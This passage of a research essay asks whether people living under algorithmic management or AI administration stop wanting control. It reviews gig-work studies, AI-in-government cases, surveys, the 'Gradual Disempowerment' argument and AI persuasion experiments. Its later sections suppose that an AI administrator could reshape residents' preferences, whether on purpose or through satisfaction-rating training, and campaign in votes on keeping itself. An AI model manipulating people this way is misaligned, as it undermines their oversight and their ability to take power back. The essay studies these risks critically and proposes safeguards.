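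Cameron says that most drivers enjoy the work or at least think it is better than their alternatives. She calls it a "good bad job," one that feels attractive and meaningful in ways that hide its structural problems. But preferring the work to the alternatives doesn't necessarily mean that drivers have come to accept the app's rules.

Individual drivers may also have taken part for less than the study's full seven years. For an earlier study, Cameron interviewed 63 drivers over five years and drove part-time for Uber for three, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This kind of research is better for explaining how people think about their work than for showing whether their desire for control has faded.

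*Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, a comparison of two of the largest platforms, found that workers had the most room to resist early in each job and less at every later stage. A driver can turn down a ride, for example, but can do little about the rating a passenger leaves afterwards. This decline happens within each job, not over years, so it isn't evidence that workers gradually give up.

### Ratings that workers can't decipher

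Small choices help less when people can't tell what their choices do. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a platform that rated them with an algorithm and kept its criteria secret. He drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observations as a registered user.

The freelancers tried to do what the algorithm rewarded but couldn't work out what that was. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others limited their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had fallen. Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage," because workers can't predict what will count as success or when it will change.

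A freelancer who takes fewer jobs may have given up, like Victor. Or she may still care a great deal about the result and be avoiding unfamiliar clients who might lower her good score, to protect her future income.

The job can also change while researchers are studying it. In *From Flexible Labour to 'Sticky Labour'* (2023), Sun, Chen and Rani used interviews and surveys from 2018 and 2019 and found that Chinese food couriers' work became less flexible, partly because platforms and staffing agencies used algorithms to tie couriers more closely to the job. They also argue that people came to see insecure platform work as normal. If couriers complained more in 2019 than in 2018, they might have wanted more control than before, or they might have wanted the same amount but had less.

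### A year is not a career

More recent research mostly covers short periods. In *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, Batu, Alan and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,000 online texts from 2025, drawn from gig-worker communities and platforms. Negative texts outnumbered both neutral and positive ones, and frustration, anxiety and anger were among the most common emotions. This is some evidence against widespread contentment, although people with a grievance have more reason to post. The researchers also point out that they measured changes in online discussion, not in individual workers.

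*Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* collected data from food delivery workers at two points in time, but its design can't show whether algorithmic management makes workers unhappy or unhappy workers judge the app more harshly.

Other studies conflict on whether algorithmic management is good or bad for workers. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* found that frustrated autonomy helped explain the link between algorithmic management and poorer health. *The power of precision* (2024) found that algorithmic monitoring supported well-being, especially when employees understood how it worked. Both results may be correct if the software differed. Employees may like software that gives them clear feedback on their own work, but couriers probably won't like software that closes their accounts without explanation.

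According to *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on autonomy and performance, many studies in this field survey people only once or cover a single platform. The review describes strong evidence that controlling surveillance harms people psychologically, but weaker evidence about long-term performance. None of these studies measured how much control the same workers wanted both before software began managing them and several years later.

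### Who is left to ask

Repeated surveys of a workforce can be misleading even if every worker answers honestly, because the workers who object most may quit between surveys. Suppose 100 drivers rate how acceptable they find the app's control over them, from 0 to 10. 40 of them rate it 3, and the other 60 rate it 7. Over the next two years, 30 of the first group and 10 of the second quit. The average rating rises from 5.4 to 6.3, although no driver has changed their mind.

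| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who rate it 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Drivers who rate it 7 | 60 | 50 |
| Average rating | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The average rating rose only because most of the drivers who disliked the app left, so the rise doesn't show that drivers got used to it. The average could rise even if the remaining drivers came to like the app less. If each of them lowered their rating by half a point, the average would still be 5.8. Replacing the drivers who left wouldn't fix this, because people who would hate the app are less likely to apply.

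Researchers can avoid the problem by continuing to interview people after they quit. In the example, the average among all 100 original drivers would still be 5.4. Tracking only the drivers who stayed would also correctly show no change. In a real workforce, however, the people who adapt most easily may also be the most likely to stay.

Firms may also be more likely to adopt the software if their employees mind it less. In every country the OECD surveyed except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers at firms without the software gave for not adopting it. If so, a survey of people who work under the software would make workers in general look more accepting than they are.

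Some workers who dislike algorithmic management can't afford to leave. A 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). Their staying doesn't mean they accept how the app treats them. Long-serving workers may include both people who like the job and people who have nowhere else to go, and the two groups may have very different views about control.

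### What years of low-control work do to people

Older studies of ordinary jobs are better evidence of long-term change, because in some of them researchers interviewed the same people again years later. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed the same American men twice, ten years apart, to study occupational self-direction, meaning how much the men could use their own judgment at work. A man has little of it if his work is simple, repetitive and closely supervised.

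In *Job Conditions and Personality* (1982), Kohn and Schooler report that jobs with more self-direction made men think more flexibly and take a more self-directed view of themselves and society. Jobs that limited self-direction had the opposite effect and encouraged conformity. They call this learning generalization, meaning that people apply what they learn at work to the rest of their lives.

But self-directed men may also look for jobs that suit them. In simplified form, researchers can allow for this with two equations:

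later outlook = a + b(earlier outlook) + c(self-direction at work) + error

later self-direction at work = d + e(earlier self-direction at work) + f(outlook) + error

Here c is how much a job changes a man's outlook relative to men who started with the same outlook, and f is how much his outlook affects the job he ends up with. Kohn and Schooler found effects in both directions. Men who thought flexibly and had a self-directed outlook tended to move over time into jobs with more responsibility and more room for their own judgment.

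This is the strongest evidence in this section that low-control work can change people. If a man's job makes him more conformist, he may be less likely to get a job that would make him more self-directed, so a small effect could build up over a career. But researchers can't tell from two interviews when a man changed or what else happened to him between them. If his job and his outlook influenced each other continuously, the results also depend on the assumptions researchers make to separate the two effects. And a man can become more deferential in general and still want a say over his shifts, so a less self-directed outlook doesn't necessarily mean a weaker desire for control.

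Robert Karasek's research in Sweden came closer to measuring political interest. He classified jobs by how much they demanded of workers and how much freedom workers had to decide how to do them. A "passive" job has low demands and little freedom. Using surveys of the same men in 1968 and 1974, he found that those with passive jobs tended to be less active in their leisure time and in politics. Men whose jobs had become more passive also tended to become less active outside work.

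Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since passive jobs are by definition undemanding. Men may have lost the habit of taking the initiative, or stopped believing that it would achieve anything. But something else, such as illness, could have led a man both to take an easier job and to stop going to meetings. Karasek also measured what men did rather than what they wanted, and as in Marienthal, people can withdraw from politics and still want a say.

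Both studies are about men in jobs that existed before algorithmic management. A warehouse worker probably has even less self-direction than many of those men had if software sets which shelf she visits next and how fast, while a ride-hail driver who chooses her own hours may have more. The results therefore apply better to software that controls each step than to software that offers choices.

### Strikes, appeals and a European law

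Workers have also resisted together. Deliveroo couriers in London went on strike in 2016 when the company planned to pay them per delivery instead of by the hour. A strike like this shows that people haven't given up on influencing their employer, but these couriers might have been content for the company to keep making the rules if it had paid more.

Demands for consultation and human review are clearer evidence of a procedural preference, because they concern how an employer makes decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers work found through apps and online platforms, includes both. According to Human Rights Watch, platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and may not leave firing to an algorithm. They also may not monitor private conversations, track off-duty workers, or try to predict who will join a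 union. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (The Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

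EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most were late. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court. Some countries already had part of the protection. Spain introduced a presumption of employment for platform workers in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

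These rights mostly let workers express their views, since a platform can consult them without doing what they ask. The directive also doesn't cover an ordinary supermarket that uses software to set shifts. The law's existence isn't evidence that most platform workers wanted it, since unions and politicians may care more about these rights than the average courier does.

### Consent, resignation or exit

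A platform's records may show few complaints and, in later surveys, rising satisfaction. This pattern has at least three possible explanations. Workers may have come to accept the rules (consent), they may have stopped trying to change them (resignation), or those who minded may have left (exit).

Cameron's drivers are the best evidence for consent, but they seem to consent to an arrangement that leaves them some control. Many of them might object if the app began assigning every ride automatically. Resignation fits some of Rahman's freelancers, and the older studies make it plausible that years of following orders would make people more passive. Exit could raise average satisfaction in any workforce that people can leave, because dissatisfied workers quit, even if nobody's attitude changes. Researchers who interview only current workers therefore can't treat rising satisfaction as evidence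 that people have adapted.

Consent, resignation and exit could all happen on the same platform. As in the town, researchers could tell consent from resignation by offering people real control, here a vote on how the app assigns jobs. If some workers who had quit came back, that would suggest they had left because they lacked control.

The directive will allow a weaker version of this test, because workers in some countries will be able to demand human review before workers in others can. Researchers could survey the same people before and after the change, including those who quit, and ask how much say they want over the rules. Counting requests for review wouldn't be enough, because a courier who never requests a review could resemble Joan, Victor or Nadia.

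## What would carry over to lasting government by AI

Nobody has lived under a lasting government by AI, so we can only guess how it would affect people's desire for control by comparing it with other cases where people lost control. Some town governments have already given AI part of their work, but residents can still vote out the politicians who did so.

### What governments have handed over

By July 2026, American states were using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) also lists benefits claims and document checks. AI can process a claim while an official still decides it. If software recommends a decision and an official has to sign it, she has the final say, but this gives her little control if she has to sign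 four hundred in a morning.

Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama as arguing that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals.

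Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleged that Diella served to hide embezzlement. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, linked Diella to a tender-rigging affair that September. Later that month, Rama was still defending Diella at the United Nations as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

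Whether or not the allegations are true, Albanians haven't lost control the way the town's residents have. An elected government created Diella, and another could abolish it. An actress whose face and voice Diella uses has also asked a court in Tirana to suspend it. The court refused but let her case go ahead.

### What people say they would accept

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported a survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has more recent and detailed figures from its international surveys, called Global Dialogues. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

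| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | 3.7% |
| Would most like another person to do so | 8.4% |
| Would most like AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Would prefer AI to apply existing rules quickly over a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
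| Say AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people | 65.8% |

People who think AI could make better decisions outnumber those who want it to decide for them by about ten to one. This suggests that many people want to decide for themselves even if AI might do it better. The comparison exaggerates this preference, because people could agree that AI might decide better without giving anything up, but they had to pick one favourite way of handling community decisions. Support for AI was also much higher when the alternative was a long meeting, so some of these people might give up their say to avoid spending an evening on it.

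The share of participants who thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives was probably 37%. Agnew, the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, gives that figure, as does a report from the project quoted in CleanTechnica (2026). The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58%, but in the quoted report that is the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives, so the 58% probably answers the question about trust. Agreement that AI could decide better rose slightly over three rounds in 2025, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

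The participants in the ninth round were internet users, and two thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. They also hadn't lived without a say for decades, so their answers are only a starting point for predicting how people who had would feel. Nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything, so there are already many people like Victor under ordinary governments.

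### How close the earlier cases are

The table compares the town with the earlier cases. "Weakens" means that the evidence points towards people wanting control less.

| Condition | In the town | Likely effect on the desire for control | Quality of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain or avoidable | Avoidable at first, then certain | Weakens it once the loss is certain | Poor: the experiments lasted minutes |
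| Sudden or gradual | Gradual | Unclear, but fewer people notice the loss | Fair: some elected governments have dismantled democracy in stages |
| Comfortable or painful | Comfortable | Unclear, but people have less reason to protest | Poor: most long-term studies involve painful losses |
| Chosen or imposed | Chosen by some, imposed on their children | Weakens it in those who chose | Poor: app workers can quit |
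| Private choice | Mostly remains | Weakens the wish for a say | Poor: the evidence is one small experiment |
| Memory of control | Dies out | Weakens it over generations | Fair: surveys cover decades, but the effect is small |
| Performance | Good, as far as residents can tell | Weakens it slightly, if at all | Poor: the evidence for autocracies conflicts |

The town's residents might lose control gradually. One year, software sorts the planning applications. A few years later it recommends decisions, and eventually the committee stops meeting because it has long agreed with every recommendation. Laurin found that people rationalized changes more once the changes took effect, and reactance requires people to notice a threat. Without a clear moment of change, both reactions may be weak, and the desire for control might fade mostly from disuse. Officials would probably also promise human review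 in the early years. As long as people believed the promise, the loss would seem avoidable, which would give them a reason to keep wanting a say.

The town's residents are comfortable, which is the biggest difference from unemployment and learned helplessness, so they would probably despair less than those two cases suggest. The town is more like the autocracies that shared benefits widely, whose former citizens were later less satisfied with democracy.

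Some residents may have voted for the system, and someone who chose a restriction has less reason to resent it. But if the voting age was 18, then thirty years after the vote nobody under 48 would have taken part in it.

People governed by AI would still choose their friends, their hobbies and what to have for dinner. Nursing-home residents often lose choices like these and want them back, so their wishes are weak evidence that people would want council votes back. Van Prooijen's experiment is more relevant, since people who had chosen their own task seemed to care little about being asked for their opinion. People with plenty of private freedom may not care much whether the administration consults them. But the experiment was about lottery tickets, and public decisions also limit private choices. Victor, for example, can't work as a mechanic in his own workshop if the system won't license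 one.

The small effects in the surveys on democracy suggest that forgetting would be slow. It could be faster in the town. People in most autocracies can still look at democracies abroad, but if every nearby town had also handed over its planning, the 28-year-old would have nothing to compare hers with.

Most of these conditions would make residents quieter. The evidence that residents would stop wanting a say is much weaker, since it comes from short experiments and small average effects.

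### When the administrator talks to everyone

Autocracies use schools and the media to shape what people want, but they have not been able to talk privately with every citizen. The town's system could do so while explaining its decisions, answering questions, helping residents write appeals, and running the survey in which they rate it. It could then change the preferences they judge it by, either on purpose or because its designers rewarded it for high ratings.

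Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently without AI ever seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
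2. If AI replaces people in those roles, firms and governments have less need of them and less reason to serve them.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to use AI anyway.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
5. People may end up unable to influence what happens to them, and possibly unable to meet their basic needs.

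Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to survive. The town is an example of relative disempowerment. They expect a government of this kind to look efficient and perhaps benevolent, with less crime and petty corruption, while citizens find it harder to understand or affect what it does.

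Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they note that culture shapes what people want. A town could therefore become better aligned by teaching its residents to want less. Kulveit and colleagues would still call the residents disempowered, but measuring alignment alone wouldn't reveal that.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose power. One could add that people who lose their incomes might strike or elect a government that bans the technology. This objection is stronger against a painful transition than a comfortable one, since someone as comfortable as Joan has little reason to interrupt AI's progress.

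The second step is also open to question. As evidence for it, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, despite its large oil revenue. This suggests that institutions may survive after a government stops needing its citizens if they were already in place.

AI can also make it easier for people to push back. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases in which AI helped cause a surge of requests to governments. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. In the earlier calculation, each application cost Victor 18. If an AI assistant cut that to 3, he would keep applying until his 32nd rejection instead of his fourth, and would probably notice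 if the rules improved. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees are among the fastest ways for governments to reduce such surges, and a fee of 15 would bring Victor's cost back to 18.

### What users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers count someone as disempowered if they believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They used AI to rate how likely each conversation was to have these effects.

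About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that distortion had actually happened were rarer, at 0.048% for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

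This kind of disempowerment is different from losing control. A prisoner can avoid it if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, and someone who willingly defers to others isn't necessarily disempowered. The idea is closer to Colburn's worry about influences that people don't know about.

The ratings matter more for the town. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and those users often expressed regret. If the town trained its system on satisfaction ratings, the town would learn about harms that residents noticed but might reward the system for harms they didn't notice.

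The raw ratings may overstate this danger. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to train Claude towards answers people prefer, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies. They studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's wishes changed over months of use.

### How long persuasion lasts

Persuasion experiments do measure changes in people's views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with someone arguing for one side. AI moved them about 13 points towards its side, compared with about 8 for elite debaters who had prepared for hours. AI seemed to be more persuasive because it made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive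 as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

But an administration could talk to residents more than once. If the effect fades at a steady rate over ten months, it loses about 17% of what is left each month. With one conversation a year, only about 1.4 points would remain by the next one. With one a month, the shift could build up to about 60 points if every conversation worked as well as the first. Later conversations would work less well, because people would soon have heard all the arguments, but an administration that talks to residents often could still have a larger lasting effect than the experiment found.

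The town's system also has each resident's records. It is unclear whether these would help it persuade residents, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on personalized messages. None of these experiments tried to change how much control people want.

### Two versions of the town

Suppose the town had developed in two ways. In the closed town, residents can complain but can never take a decision back. In the ballot town, they vote in secret every five years on whether to return housing, planning or licensing to an elected council. (Strictly speaking, the ballot town doesn't have an AI-run administration, because residents can readily take the power back.)

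The vote is useful only if a council could take over. So in the ballot town, a panel of residents decides one planning case in twenty, so that some people always know how to do it. The town also owns its records and can run its services without the company that supplied the AI. A town that couldn't read its own planning files would have trouble taking planning back, even if residents voted to. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* asks who controls the AI that governments buy, and whether public services are turning into private black boxes.

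Victor never learns in the closed town whether his chances have improved, but in the ballot town he sees the panel approve somebody's workshop and applies again. Nadia can vote for a council without revealing her vote to the licensing system, and she can see from the count how many of her neighbours agree. Joan votes to keep the system. Her contentment is better evidence than it was, because she turned down a real alternative.

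The 28-year-old might differ most between the two towns. In the ballot town, she grows up believing she can vote to return to the council, so reactance theory predicts that she would resent losing that vote, even if she always voted to keep the system.

The ballot would also limit how long mistakes last. In the earlier example of harmful rules, residents who used each ballot to repeal any such rule would live under one for an average of about 0.9 years out of thirty, compared with 4.2 in the closed town. If they never voted for change, the two towns would do equally badly.

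The 13-point shift in the persuasion results faded to 2 points within a year, but it is large enough to win a vote held the day after the conversation. The ballot town would therefore need someone other than the system to explain the choice to residents, and would have to stop the system from campaigning.

The ballot also has a cost for Joan, who would have to live with a slow, incompetent council if a majority brought one back.

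### A study that could separate them

Suppose a government plans to hand local benefits and planning to AI in 40 towns. It could choose 20 by lot to start now, while the other 20 keep their councils for ten more years. Independent researchers would interview 200 residents of each town before the change and every year afterwards, including people who move away. They would ask how much say people want over particular decisions, how much they think they have, and how their lives are going. The administration would never see the answers.

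After ten years, the researchers would offer residents a seat on a panel with real power over local cases. They would randomly vary the offer in two ways. Some residents could accept in secret, while others would have their names published. Some would first see proof that the administration had carried out a panel's decisions, and others would see none. Suppose these shares accepted in the 20 towns with AI:

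| | No proof | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Names published | 10% | 25% |
| Secret | 18% | 38% |

Secrecy alone raises acceptance by 8 points, which suggests that about 8% of residents want a say but are afraid to ask. Proof alone raises it by 15 points, which suggests that about 15% had given up. Another 5% seem to need both. The remaining 62% refuse even when accepting is safe and likely to achieve something. If 55% refuse the same offer in the towns that kept their councils, the 7-point difference might come from people who had stopped wanting a say.

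With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the figures for fear and resignation would be accurate to within 3 or 4 points. If residents of the same town resemble one another slightly (a correlation of 0.02), the 7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The yearly interviews would show whether the people who refused had wanted a say before the change.

The researchers could also test whether the system had talked people out of wanting control. They would randomly choose some residents to receive plain written notices instead of talking with the system. If these residents went on wanting more say than their neighbours did, the conversations would probably have reduced the neighbours' desire for control.

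Schulz and Hanusa's follow-up of the student visits suggests that losing a seat on the panel could be worse than never having one, so residents should be able to keep their seats after the study ends. The study would also have to run for at least 18 years to include adults born under the new administration. If it began in 2027, the first of them could take part in 2045.
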